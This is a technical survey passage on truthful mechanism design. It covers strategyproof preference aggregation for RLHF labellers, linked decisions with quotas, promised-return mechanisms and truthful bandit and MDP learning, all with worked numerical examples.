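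Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no strategyproof algorithm can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. In their construction, every labeller has a different favourite worth 1 and the same second choice worth almost 1, and everything else is worth almost nothing. With four labellers, the shared second choice gives a welfare of almost 4, while a dictatorship, which picks one labeller's favourite, gives about 1.

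The argument needs a repair for randomized algorithms. Kleine Buening and colleagues take Gibbard's theorem to allow only lotteries over dictatorships and duples, but it also allows other unilateral rules. One of these draws a labeller at random and adopts either of that labeller's two favourites with equal probability. It finds the shared option half the time and achieves a welfare of about 2.5, well above a quarter of the best. The bound holds again if each labeller has 100 options worth almost 1, only one of which is shared. A unilateral rule can't identify the shared option from one labeller's values, so it finds that option on average only once in 100 tries, and welfare falls to about 1. Duples rarely find it either, since they only choose between two fixed options.

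The proof uses one state and one step, so the bound applies to MDPs as a class only because the class includes one-step problems. For a particular MDP with many periods, the best strategyproof rule may do better or worse than 1/k, depending on which rankings the rewards can represent.

### Voting on features

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the bound by assuming that the feature totals a policy can achieve form a *hyperrectangle*, a box with sides parallel to the axes. This means that the planner can set each feature's total anywhere between its limits, whatever it does with the others. Their algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

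1. It estimates each labeller's feature weights by maximum likelihood, which means finding the weights that make the labeller's answers most probable.
2. It surrounds each estimate with a set of weights that fit the answers nearly as well.
3. It picks one weight vector from each labeller's set and takes the median for each feature. Repeating this for every possible pick gives a set of medians.
4. It scores each policy by its lowest return over that set of medians, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

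Suppose first that the algorithm knows the reported weights exactly. The best policy for the median weights sets each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so with an odd number of labellers this is a majority vote on each feature. A labeller who wants more of a feature can't get more of it by misreporting, and the features don't constrain each other, so the algorithm is exactly strategyproof. This is the same argument as for majority votes in each period, with features in place of periods.

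The assumption is therefore a form of separability. It holds if the planner chooses between two options in each period, no choice affects later states, and each period's choice is its own feature. It fails when features compete for the same time. Suppose a machine can work on only one of two jobs, and three labellers report these weights:

| Labeller | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 2.5 |
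| Ben | 2 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 |
| Median | 2 | 2.5 |

The planner runs job 2. If Ana claims that job 2 is worth 0 to her, its median reported value falls to 1, and the planner runs job 1, which she prefers. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their results from single decisions to MDPs, but only under an assumption that excludes any case where doing more of one thing now limits what the planner can do later. If every action in every state were its own feature, the assumption would always fail, because time spent on one action is not available for another.

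### What errors in the estimates cost

In practice the algorithm has to infer the weights from noisy answers, so it is only *approximately strategyproof*, and labellers can gain a little by lying. A labeller who slightly likes a feature answers questions about it almost at random, and the algorithm may infer that the labeller dislikes it. The labeller would prevent that mistake by answering as if the preference were strong.

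With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the gain from lying is, with high probability, at most proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithms. The number κ measures how poorly a labeller's comparisons cover the features of every possible policy, so it is large if they hardly vary some feature that policies can change. Guarantees for learning from existing data usually need good coverage only of the best policy, but here a lie could lead the planner to any policy, so the comparisons have to cover them all. A labeller's answers don't affect κ, so the planner can choose comparisons that keep it small.

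The welfare loss has two parts. The first comes from using the median weights instead of the average ones, and is proportional to √(d/k), where k is the number of labellers. The second comes from estimation errors, and is proportional to how poorly the data cover the best policy and to k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons each labeller answers. Adding labellers reduces the first part and increases the second. To keep the second part constant while the number of labellers doubles, each labeller has to answer four times as many comparisons.

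The first part shrinks with more labellers only if the median of people's weights is close to their average, as in a symmetric distribution. Suppose 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of −4. The median is 1 but the average is −1, so the algorithm will increase the feature and reduce welfare, however many labellers it asks. The planner ignores how much people care in order to keep them honest, as with the votes in each period.

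### Voting on queries

Wojtowicz and colleagues drop the assumption that the achievable feature averages form a box. They consider an AI model that answers many separate queries, each with two possible responses, and people's values are again weighted sums of features. Changing the answer to one query moves the model's average features along a line segment. The achievable averages are the sum of these segments, which is a box with sides parallel to the axes only if each query affects a single feature. But the planner can hold the vote on queries instead of features. A person's reported weights determine which response they prefer for each query, and any voting rule in which extra support never hurts a response is strategyproof.

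This rule is again a majority vote on separate decisions, and it requires that the answer to one query not affect which queries come next. That is reasonable for unrelated questions from different users. But in a long conversation, or when an agent acts over many steps, each response changes what follows, so voters can manipulate the vote in the same way as the vote on a facility that is costly to move.

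In the same model, ordinary RLHF pools all answers and fits one reward function. If labellers always choose the response they prefer, and the trained model faces the same distribution of queries it was trained on, pooled RLHF behaves like a vote on each query and is strategyproof. If each labeller also gives the same share of the answers on every query, it is a random dictatorship. This is consistent with the results of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who study methods that estimate how strongly each person feels and then add up the estimates or protect the worst-off person. Pooled answers without noise contain no information about the strength of preferences, so nobody can exaggerate it. When people answer noisily, pooled RLHF only approximates a vote.

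Whether annotators can gain by misreporting also depends on how the system uses the reward function. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recounts a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooled comparisons implicitly follow the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every option ranked below it. Under this rule, if the system picks the best of many responses, an annotator can help a favourite response by ranking its strongest rival last. If the system only ever decides between two responses, that lie only gives the annotator the worse response in some pairs.

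Other work accepts manipulation and limits its effect. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that chooses responses roughly in proportion to the size of the groups that favour them, and proves that a group with a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite response above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. The bound still allows a group with 20 per cent of the population to reach 60 per cent.

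The welfare loss from random dictatorship can also be larger than 1/k suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare relative to a model that answers at random, so some people's returns can be negative. They show that the worst-case loss then has no limit. This happens when a few people care strongly about something and almost everyone else has a weak preference the other way, because a random dictatorship then usually follows the weak preference.

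With weights fitted to real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses, the strategyproof rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four cases. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but disagreed about how much each mattered. In the trolley problems and AI responses, they also disagreed about whether some features were good or bad. Some of the 2,387 people who had compared AI responses were worse off under the strategyproof rule than under a model that answers at random, and the same was true under the welfare-maximising model and ordinary RLHF.

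## Can future decisions take the place of payments?

A planner who makes only one decision and cannot use payments can offer little beyond dictatorships, lotteries and majority votes, none of which accounts for how much an agent cares about the outcome. A planner who makes many decisions can also let agents give up influence over later decisions in exchange for more influence now.

Suppose a planner gives one item to Ana or Ben in each round. Each values it at 1 or 3, with equal chance and independently of other rounds. The planner gives the item to whoever claims the higher value and tosses a coin if the claims are equal. Exaggerating carries no penalty, so both always claim 3, the coin decides every round, and welfare averages 2. With honest claims, the item would be worth 3 to its owner in three rounds out of four and 1 in the other, an average of 2.5.

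Now suppose each agent must claim 3 in exactly half the rounds. Claiming 3 instead of 1 raises Ana's chance of getting the item from 1/2 to 1 if Ben claims 1, and from 0 to 1/2 if he claims 3. Either way, the increase of one half is worth 1.5 to her when her value is 3, and 0.5 when her value is 1. Her number of these claims is fixed, so she does best to use them when her value is 3.

She can't always be honest, because her values won't always split evenly between 1 and 3. Over 100 rounds, the number of 3s differs from 50 by about 4 on average. If she has 54, she must claim 1 in four of those rounds, and if she has 46, she must claim 3 in four rounds where her value is 1. These forced lies reduce welfare to 2.46 per round. Over 10,000 rounds she has to lie about 40 times, which is 0.4 per cent of her claims, and welfare is 2.496 per round.

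Ana doesn't need to know her future values. She claims 3 whenever her value is 3, until she runs out of such claims. When her value is 1, she claims 3 only if she has as many of those claims left as there are rounds left.

### Linking many decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove that such quotas work for any decision that repeats in independent copies. The planner knows how often each agent should have each type, requires each agent's claims to match those frequencies, and applies a target rule as if the claims were true. With K copies, there is an equilibrium in which agents lie only when the quotas force them to, which happens on a share of the copies of order 1/√K. As K grows, the decisions approach those of the target rule. The proof assumes private values and finitely many types, independent across agents and copies.

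The target must also be Pareto-efficient on average, meaning that no other rule gives one agent a higher expected return without giving another a lower one. If Ana could gain by swapping her claims between two copies, a rule with the swap built in would be better for her and no worse for Ben, who would face the same mix of claims from her either way. The equal-returns rule for sharing a machine fails this condition. It gives Ana a smaller share when her value is higher, so she would gain by swapping the two claims, and neither quotas nor payments can make the rule truthful.

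Ben's quota keeps his claims at the expected frequencies whatever strategy he follows, so Ana can secure nearly her target return by being as truthful as her own quota allows. Ben can do the same, and since the target is efficient, neither can get much more. Every equilibrium therefore gives returns close to the target. With three agents, two could each respect their quotas but coordinate their claims against the third, so the planner also checks the joint frequencies of the agents' claims. If a group's claims are too far from the expected frequencies, the planner replaces them with random ones.

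Apart from the forced lies, this is Bayesian truthfulness but not strategyproofness, as Jackson and Sonnenschein's voting example can illustrate. Two agents choose between a and b many times, and each prefers one of them by 1 or by 2, with all four cases equally likely. If the planner treats each decision separately, both agents claim a strong preference, so the planner can do no better than a vote with a coin toss for ties. The vote improves expected welfare by 0.75 per decision over always choosing a, and with quotas the improvement approaches 0.875.

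Suppose Ana prefers b by 2 on Monday's decision and by 1 on Tuesday's, and she knows that Ben will claim to prefer b by 1 on Monday and a by 1 on Tuesday. If she is honest, b wins on Monday and Tuesday is a tie, so she gains 2.5 on average. If she swaps her claims, b wins both times and she gains 3. Honesty wastes her stronger claim on Monday, when Ben already agrees with her. This problem didn't arise in the example with the item, because a higher claim had the same effect whatever Ben claimed. Honesty is best only as long as an agent can't tell what the others will claim on each decision.

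Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, correct the original bound on the number of lies. For example, with values of 1, 2 and 3, an agent may have one more 1 and one fewer 3 than the quota requires. One lie would meet the quota, but the agent can do better with two, claiming 3 when its value is 2 and 2 when its value is 1. Under the corrected, looser bound, the share of lies still goes to zero as the number of copies grows.

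Linking can also help where payments alone fall short. In another of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, a buyer's and a seller's values for an object are random, and no mechanism for a single trade is efficient, truthful and acceptable to both. If they instead face 500 trades, and each must claim each of five possible values in a fifth of them, nearly all the efficient trades take place. A seller who by chance has high values in all 500 would lose by taking part, so the planner lets agents withdraw from the whole package after seeing the results. The planner can't let them withdraw from single trades, because they could then lie in some and withdraw from those that turned out badly. *A note on linked bargaining* gives agents a slightly richer set of claims, and the efficiency loss then shrinks exponentially with the number of trades.

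### Storable votes

Jackson and Sonnenschein began their work after seeing Alessandra Casella's *storable votes*, a system in which voters receive one vote for each decision and may save votes for later ones. In the last section's example, Ana, Ben and Cleo each cared a lot about a different one of three periods, and majority voting gave each 2 when 5 was possible. If each has three votes and casts all three in the period that matters most to them, each wins that period and gets 5. Ana could win her period with one vote, but the two she saved wouldn't beat the three that Ben or Cleo casts later.

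With storable votes, the planner doesn't ask voters for their values, so truthfulness can only mean that they support what they prefer and spend more votes when they care more. How many votes they should spend depends on what they expect others to do. As Jackson and Sonnenschein describe it, Casella's result is only that storable votes in some cases have an equilibrium that is better for everyone than separate votes.

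### Values that persist

Quotas can fail when an agent's value in one round helps to predict its value in the next. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) studies types that follow a Markov chain, so the chance of each type next round depends only on the current type. The lie in its example, which has two colluding firms, also works when an item is being allocated.

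Suppose Ana values the item at 5 or 2 and Ben values it at 4 or 1. Each value carries over to the next round with probability 0.9, and each agent may claim the higher value in half the rounds. Ben should get the item only when his value is 4 and Ana's is 2, which happens in a quarter of the rounds and gives him an average value of 1 per round. Suppose he instead claims 4 exactly when Ana claimed 2 in the previous round. This meets his quota and gets him the item in 45 per cent of the rounds. His claims ignore his own value, so the item is worth 2.5 to him on average when he gets it, but his average value per round rises to 1.125. Ana's falls from 3 to 2.6, and welfare falls from 4 to 3.725.

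This is a contingent deviation, and the planner can detect it from conditional frequencies. In rounds that follow a claim of 2 by Ana and 1 by Ben, an honest Ben would claim 4 one time in ten, but the lying Ben always does. Escobar and Toikka's planner runs such a test for every combination of the previous round's claims and the other agent's current claim. If an agent fails, the planner replaces its later reports with random draws from the agent's Markov chain. Testing whether the two agents' claims are independent wouldn't be enough, because Ben could make an honest Ana fail that test by correlating his claims with hers.

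An honest agent is very likely to pass the test whatever the other agent does, and the claims it faces have the same distribution as honest ones. It can therefore secure nearly its target return. As with quotas, returns in every equilibrium are then close to the target if there are many rounds and the agents are patient. Honesty is nearly a best choice when the others are honest, but Escobar and Toikka guarantee only the returns and don't work out what agents report in equilibrium.

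All these results need types that keep returning to the same long-run pattern. The planner can't check any single claim, only whether an agent's claims as a whole look like an honest agent's, so it must know what those look like over time. Agents also have nothing to trade unless the item will be worth more or less to them in later rounds than it is now. Suppose each agent draws a value of 1 or 3 once and keeps it forever. Under the quotas, an agent whose value is always 3 must claim 1 half the time, and welfare averages 2, the same as without quotas.

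Escobar and Toikka therefore assume that every type can eventually follow every other. They note that in some games with permanent types, even extremely patient agents can't come close to efficiency. They also assume that the planner's decisions don't affect how types change, which excludes a licence whose holder learns its value by using it. If a facility's site is fixed permanently, there is no later decision to trade.

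*Prior-free dynamic allocation under limited liability* (Chassang and Kapon, 2022) drops the assumption of a repeating pattern but brings back limited payments. Agents can pay only out of what the planner's decisions earn them, so they sometimes can't afford a pivot payment. The planner tracks how far each agent has fallen behind on payments and is more likely to ignore reports from agents who are further behind. Agents who resume paying soon regain their influence. Values may follow any process that the decisions don't affect, and honest reporting is approximately an equilibrium over many rounds. Other equilibria may exist, including some in which agents collude.

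### A promised return as the planner's record

Simple quotas are not the best a planner can do with a limited number of rounds. Guo and Hörner (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money*, find the best mechanism for one agent whose value is either high or low. Suppose the agent again values an item at 1 or 3 with equal chance each round, and each item costs the planner 2 to supply. On average, supplying it only when the agent values it at 3 gains 0.5 per round after costs, while always or never supplying it gains nothing. With payments, the planner could get the 0.5 by charging 2 per item.

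Without payments, the planner tracks the return it has promised the agent from now on, which works like a bank balance. With a discount factor of 0.9, getting the item in every round is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the balance lies between 0 and 20. Each round, the planner deducts 1, or 2 if the agent takes the item, and then adds one ninth of what remains as interest.

An agent that values the item at 1 gains nothing by asking for it, because it also loses 1 from its balance. An agent that values it at 3 gains 2. Honesty is therefore exactly optimal in every round, and there are no other agents whose plans could change this.

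The scheme resembles a fixed stock of tokens, but the total number of items isn't set in advance. An agent with a balance of 10 who takes six items in a row has 1.2 left. An agent with a balance of 12 who declines an item ends up with 12.2. Below 10, the balance shrinks even if the agent declines, because the interest no longer covers the fixed charge.

### Why efficiency falls over time

At first the planner supplies the item exactly when that is efficient. It puts off inefficient decisions as long as it can, because the best time to honour a promise is when the item is worth 3. But the balance has to depend on every report to keep the agent honest, and it tends to drift. Efficient supply is worth 1.5 per round to the agent, or 15 in total, and the balance tends to grow when it is above 15 and shrink when it is below.

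Eventually the balance reaches 0 or 20 and stays there. At 0 the agent never gets the item again, and at 20 it always does, whatever it reports. In this example, with the best opening balance, the agent is three times as likely to end at 0 as at 20. Guo and Hörner show that these odds depend on the values and the cost but not on how patient the agent is, though the balance takes longer to reach 0 or 20 when the agent is more patient.

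With payments, a revenue-seeking planner's distortions often fade, as the handicaps in an earlier section do. The planner can settle each claim immediately with money, whereas promises about future decisions accumulate until they reach a limit. Even a planner who can pay the agent, but not charge it, may prefer promises. If money paid out counts as a loss, such a planner pays nothing when wasting an item is a smaller loss than the payment needed to make the agent give up an item it values little.

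The loss per round from this mechanism shrinks in proportion to 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. With a fixed stock of tokens, it shrinks only in proportion to the square root of 1 − δ. If we treat 1/(1 − δ) as the number of rounds that matter, going from 100 rounds to 10,000 divides the loss by about 100 with this mechanism and by about 10 with tokens. The faster rate is possible only because the agent doesn't know its future values. An agent that knew them all in advance would have more private information, and no mechanism could improve on the slower rate.

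Persistent types make promises less effective. An agent whose value is 3 today expects to value the next few items more than an agent whose value is 1 today, so the same promise is worth different amounts to them. The planner must therefore record two promised returns, one for each current value. Guo and Hörner express this pair as the number of consecutive rounds in which the agent may take the item without reporting its value.

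They prove that in continuous time the planner's gain falls as types become more persistent. When types change very quickly, the gain approaches 0.5 per round, which is what the planner would achieve if it knew the values. When types hardly ever change, the gain falls to that of the better fixed choice between always and never supplying, which is zero in this example. An agent whose value is permanently 1 makes the same trade-offs between items now and items later as one whose value is permanently 3, so the planner cannot tell them apart by offering exchanges between rounds. If values alternated strictly between 1 and 3, this problem would disappear, because the planner could let the agent choose between receiving the item in all odd rounds and in all even rounds, and the agent would choose the rounds in which it values the item at 3.

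### Guarantees when the planner doesn't know the distributions

Quotas require the planner to know how often each agent has each value. In a payment-free version of Csóka's 2025 mechanism, the agents report this information at the start. In his example, one item goes to one of three agents in each of T rounds, and values are independent across rounds. One agent's value is spread evenly between 2 and 14, another's between 5 and 11, and the third always values the item at 8.

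Each agent gets a guarantee based on what it could expect per round if all three agents had its distribution and the item always went to the agent with the highest value. This expected value is 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67 for the three agents. With two agents and the earlier values of 1 or 3, the same calculation gives 1.25 each, which quotas achieve in the long run.

Given these reports, the planner multiplies the three claims by 0.84, 0.96 and 1 and gives the item to the agent with the highest result. It also records imaginary payments between each pair of agents for how their reports affect each other. An honest agent's imaginary payments average zero, so its balance after T rounds is usually of the order of √T. The planner allows an overdraft of the order of √T ln T and excludes any agent that exceeds it from all remaining rounds. An honest agent is very unlikely to reach that limit, while one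 that keeps exaggerating will exceed it.

These overdrafts limit what the others can take from an honest agent before the planner stops them. For the agent with values between 2 and 14, the guarantee over T rounds is 3.67T − 10.26√T ln T − 13.25. The loss relative to 3.67T grows more slowly than T, so the guaranteed average per round approaches 3.67. It is 1.41 after 1,000 rounds, 2.72 after 10,000 and 3.52 after a million. An agent that got the item in a random third of the rounds would average 2.67, which the guarantee exceeds only after roughly 9,000 rounds. Csóka conjectures that better mechanisms could reduce the loss to the order of ln T.

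Like the floors in the version with payments, this guarantee holds even if the other agents collude and lie about their distributions, but it doesn't make honesty the best choice. Csóka also proves that the long-run levels are close to the best possible. No rule can give every agent more than 1.283 times its level, or more than 1.147 times if the rule keeps each agent to the same share of the rounds.

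### Approval votes over many rounds

The mechanisms so far that serve several agents all give up strategyproofness. *Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) studies which goals are compatible with strategyproofness when agents can only approve or disapprove of options. At the start, each agent reports which options it approves of in each round. Its return is the number of rounds in which the planner picks an option it approves of.

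Maximising the total of these returns is strategyproof. The planner picks the option with the most approvals in each round, and an agent can only hurt itself by approving of an option it dislikes or withholding approval from one it likes. Rewards are assumed to be 0 or 1, so agents cannot exaggerate how much they like an option. But if 51 per cent of the agents approve of one option in every round and the rest approve of another, the minority never receives any reward.

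A planner who maximises the worst-off agent's return would avoid this, but no such rule is strategyproof unless it uses chance. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo all approve of x in the first of two rounds, each approves of a different option in the second, and the planner breaks ties in favour of Ana, then Ben. The planner picks x and then Ana's option, so Ben gets a return of 1. If Ben claims to approve only of y in the first round, the planner can give everyone an option they say they approve of only by picking x and then Ben's option, so he gets 2. He gains by hiding his approval of a popular option because the planner would otherwise count it as a benefit he has already received.

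Elkind and colleagues also consider a weaker standard due to Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill. A mechanism is *not obviously manipulable* if no lie improves an agent's worst or best possible result across all the reports others might make. Maximising the worst-off agent's return fails even this test if agents may disapprove of every option in a round. Suppose Ana approves of both options in the first round and only one in the second. If she is honest, the planner may choose Ben's option in the second round, which leaves her with a return of 1. If she claims to dislike both first-round options, the planner can give her a positive return only by choosing her option in the second round. She then gets 2 whatever Ben reports, provided that ties favour her. If ties favour Ben, he can use the same lie.

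If every agent must approve of at least one option in each round, and the planner breaks ties in a fixed order of agents, the rule passes the test. Ben's lie about y still helps him when the others report as above, but it can also leave him worse off. If Ana and Cleo had approved of both x and y in the first round, his lie would have led the planner to pick y and then Ana's option, giving Ben nothing. Honesty would have given him 1. The weaker standard therefore deters only agents who don't know what the others will report.

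## What does truthfulness cost when the planner must also learn?

So far the planner has known the probabilities of what its actions lead to. Bidders in the bandit auctions learned their values by trying the item, but the planner knew how those values would change. But a website that sells advertising space doesn't know how often visitors will click on each ad, and it can find out only by showing the ads. It also has to set payments, and each agent's pivot payment depends on what would have happened without that agent, which the website hasn't seen.

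### Regret

Suppose the website shows each visitor either Ana's ad or Ben's. A click is worth 1 to Ana and 1.5 to Ben. Visitors click on Ana's ad with probability 0.10 and on Ben's with probability 0.06, so showing Ana's ad is worth 0.10 per round on average and showing Ben's is worth 0.09. A planner who knew these numbers would show Ana's ad every time. The planner's *regret* after T rounds is the expected welfare it loses compared with always making the best single choice. Here it loses 0.01 each time it shows Ben's ad. Payments don't affect regret, because they only move money between the agents and the planner.

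If the agents were honest, this would be the *multi-armed bandit problem*, in which a decision-maker divides its rounds between exploration (trying options to learn about them) and exploitation (using the option that looks best). Good algorithms do both at once and stop trying an option once the evidence suggests it is worse. Their worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. No algorithm can improve on that order, because T rounds are too few to tell apart two ads whose values differ by about 1/√T per round, and showing the wrong one throughout loses about √T in total value.

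### Payments that depend on unseen clicks

Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, ask how this rate changes if the planner must also get advertisers to report their values truthfully. Each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it and reports that value once, before the first round. Nobody knows the click rates. The planner collects payments after the last round.

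An agent's type is a single number here, so the choice rule determines the payments, as it did when Ana and Ben shared a machine. To calculate a payment, the planner must know how many clicks the agent would have received at each lower bid.

Suppose a planner shows one ad in each of two rounds, starting with the higher bidder's. If Ana bids higher, her ad is shown in both rounds. If Ben bids higher, his ad is shown again if the first visitor clicks on it, and otherwise Ana's ad is shown in the second round. Ana values each click at 3 and bids 3, Ben bids 2, and both visitors click on Ana's ad.

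| Would the first visitor have clicked on Ben's ad? | Ana's clicks if she bids below 2 | Ana's clicks if she bids above 2 | Truthful payment for a bid above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the answer is no, a bid below 2 brings Ana one free click. A bid above 2 brings one more, which must cost 2 so that she wants it exactly when a click is worth more than 2 to her. If the answer is yes, the higher bid brings two more clicks, which must cost 4. But the planner showed Ana's ad to the first visitor, so it will never learn the answer. If it charges 4 when the answer is no, Ana nets 2 by being honest and 3 by bidding below 2. If it charges 2 when the answer is yes, an agent who values a click at 1.5 gains 1 by bidding above 2.

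The problem comes from the first round, where the choice depends on the bids and the result affects a later choice. Babaioff and colleagues call a round *influential* if a click in it could change whose ad the planner shows later. They prove that a truthful rule for two agents has to be *exploration-separated*, meaning the choice in an influential round can't depend on the bids. The planner therefore can't learn from rounds in which it uses the bids.

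### The premises

The theorem for two agents rests on these conditions:

- Honesty is best for every bid of the other agent and every pattern of clicks, so no agent would regret an honest bid even after seeing all the clicks.
- The planner shows one ad in every round and doesn't use chance.
- Payments depend only on the bids and on clicks that the planner has seen. Nobody pays more than their bid per click, and nobody receives money.
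- Multiplying all the bids by the same positive number doesn't change the planner's choices.
- Choices don't hinge on exact bids, so that a choice made at one bid also occurs over some interval of bids around it.

Under these conditions, truthful payments exist if and only if the rule is exploration-separated and *pointwise monotone*, meaning an agent never loses a round by raising its bid. The two-round rule is pointwise monotone, so it fails only because it mixes learning with the use of bids.

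With three or more agents, the requirement is weaker. If the result of an influential round affects an agent's later rounds, that agent must not be able to change the choice in the influential round by raising its bid, but other agents' bids may affect the choice.

### From the square root of T to T to the power 2/3

Separation increases regret because the planner explores without regard to the bids. If it explores for N of the T rounds, it may spend many of them on an agent whose bid is far too low, and so lose an amount proportional to N. Its estimates of the click rates will then be off by about 1/√N, so it may lose about T/√N by showing the wrong ad in the remaining rounds. The sum N + T/√N is smallest when N is of order T^(2/3), and the regret is then of the same order. Over a million rounds this is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 if regret were of order √T. The average loss falls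 to 0.01 per round after about a million rounds instead of 10,000.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that no exploration-separated rule has worst-case regret of a lower order. For two agents, the bound holds even without the premise about multiplying the bids, if values can be large enough. For three or more agents, they also assume that a change in Ana's bid can't move a round from Ben to Cleo, and they leave open whether the bound holds without this assumption.

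The gap is wider when one ad is clearly better than the others. An ordinary algorithm soon identifies the best ad, so its regret grows only logarithmically in T. A separated rule whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than T still has regret that grows as a power of T, because it must explore enough to handle close cases before there is evidence of whether the case is close.

A simple mechanism reaches the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. The planner shows every ad for the same number of free rounds, fixed in advance. It then multiplies each agent's bid by the clicks their ad received and gives all the remaining rounds to the agent with the highest product. Suppose Ana got 10 clicks and bid 3, and Ben got 20 and bid 1. The products are 30 and 20, so Ana wins and pays 2 per click, the lowest bid with which she would have won. Her bid affects whether she wins but not her price, so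 bidding her true value is exactly optimal, however inaccurate the estimated click rates are.

### Recovering the loss with random payments

If the planner can't calculate what would have happened at a lower bid, it can occasionally lower the bid and observe the result. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, build a mechanism on this idea. Before the first round, the planner has a small probability μ of replacing each bid with a random lower one. It then runs its rule once on the resulting bids. Every agent pays its original bid for each click, but an agent whose bid the planner lowered gets back 1/μ times its total payment.

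Suppose Ana bids 3 and the rule gives her clicks only if her bid is above 2. She normally pays 3 per click. With probability μ = 0.01, the planner replaces her bid with a lower one, drawn roughly uniformly between 0 and 3. About a third of these draws are still above 2, and she then pays 3 per click but gets back 300, for a net gain of 297. On average she pays 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 1/3 × 297 = 1.98, which is almost exactly the truthful price of 2.

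The method works for any rule under which a higher bid never reduces an agent's clicks. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins also found a deterministic rule of this kind with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Applying the method to this rule removes almost all of the welfare loss. Their result also shows that missing information held back deterministic mechanisms, since a suitable choice rule exists and only its payments are impossible to compute.

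In exchange, the planner accepts a weaker guarantee, under which honesty is still best for every pattern of clicks and all bids by the others, but only on average over the planner's own random draws. Randomising over exploration-separated rules that are each truthful still gives regret of order T^(2/3).

The payments also become very uneven. An honest agent never loses money, but in 99 runs out of 100 it pays exactly what its clicks are worth, so its whole benefit comes from rare refunds. An agent that dislikes risk therefore has reason to bid less than its value. The planner can make the refunds smaller only by changing bids more often, which lowers welfare. With two agents, a million rounds and values of at most 1, setting μ to 0.0005 keeps the extra welfare loss below 1,000, but each refund is then 2,000 times the original charge. Christopher Wilkens and Balasubramanian Sivan later proved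 that no general method of this kind achieves a better worst-case trade-off.

### Agents who don't know their own values

Unlike the advertisers, who knew what a click was worth to them, the agents in *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) learn the value of an allocation only by experiencing it. They could be customers trying different levels of a cloud service, for example. After each round they report their reward, and the planner can't check it. An agent can lie in every round, perhaps accepting a loss now to get better allocations later.

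In this setting the order T^(2/3) appears even if everyone is honest. Suppose an item is worth 0.9 per round to Ana on average and 0.5 to Ben, and the planner knows neither number. A planner interested only in welfare would soon stop giving it to Ben. But Ana's pivot payment is Ben's average value, so an error in estimating that value recurs in every round she pays. After N trials with Ben, the accumulated error is about T/√N, and each trial reduces welfare by 0.4, so the same calculation as before gives T^(2/3). The error reduces Ana's payoff if she is overcharged and the planner's if she is undercharged. The lower bound of Kandasamy and colleagues therefore applies to the largest of three shortfalls relative to pivot payments with known values: the agents' total payoff, the planner's payoff, and social welfare multiplied by the number of agents.

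Their mechanism alternates short exploration periods, in which agents pay nothing, with longer periods in which the planner uses its estimates to choose allocations and set payments. In one version, the planner uses only the reports from the exploration periods, and an agent's total gain from lying is at most of order T^(2/3), whatever the others do. In the other version, the planner uses all the reports. Honest agents are then at less risk of overpaying, since their total loss is at most of order √T instead of T^(2/3), but the limit on gains from lying holds only if the others are honest.

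### Learning a whole MDP

In an MDP the planner also has to learn the transition probabilities, and there are far too many policies to try each one. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, by Lyu and colleagues, covers MDPs that run for T episodes of fixed length, with rewards and transition probabilities that are linear in known features. The planner wants to use the pivot payments for whole policies, which are exactly truthful when it knows the MDP.

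Each agent's payment depends on the policy that would be best without that agent, and the planner never runs those policies. Ordinary learning algorithms concentrate on policies that might be best for everyone, so they may collect little data about the other policies. Lyu and colleagues therefore have the planner spend about T^(2/3) episodes on *reward-free exploration*, in which it ignores the agents' rewards when choosing actions and explores the parts of the MDP it knows least about. During this phase it records the rewards that the agents report and charges nothing. Afterwards it computes a policy and payments from the data.

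If the agents are honest, social welfare, each agent's payoff and the planner's payoff all fall short of their values under the exact mechanism by at most order T^(2/3). The largest of these shortfalls, weighted as before, also has a lower bound of order T^(2/3). If the planner keeps learning after the exploration phase, the welfare loss after that phase falls to order √T, but the loss during exploration is still of order T^(2/3).

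Truthfulness holds only approximately while the planner is learning. An agent's total gain from lying over T episodes is at most of order T^(2/3), so its average gain per episode goes to zero, even if other agents lie. The participation guarantee is also approximate, because an honest agent may lose money overall, though its average loss per episode goes to zero. Lyu and colleagues define a lying agent as one that reports as if it had a different reward function, which leaves out lies that depend on what the agent has learned along the way.

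The advertising auction stayed exactly truthful because a mistaken click rate only changed the price at which an agent won. In an MDP, mistaken estimates can make lying profitable. For example, Ben gained by hiding his interest in R when the planner wrongly estimated that site L was permanent.

### An MDP that never restarts

A market or a hospital doesn't return to its starting state every few steps. Leon and Etesami (2025), in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*, study one continuing MDP in which agents care about their average reward. A lying agent can do more damage here, because it may steer the process into bad states that the planner may need many rounds to leave. They assume that every action in every state leads to each state with at least some fixed positive probability, which rules out permanent decisions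 such as Ana and Ben's choice of site.

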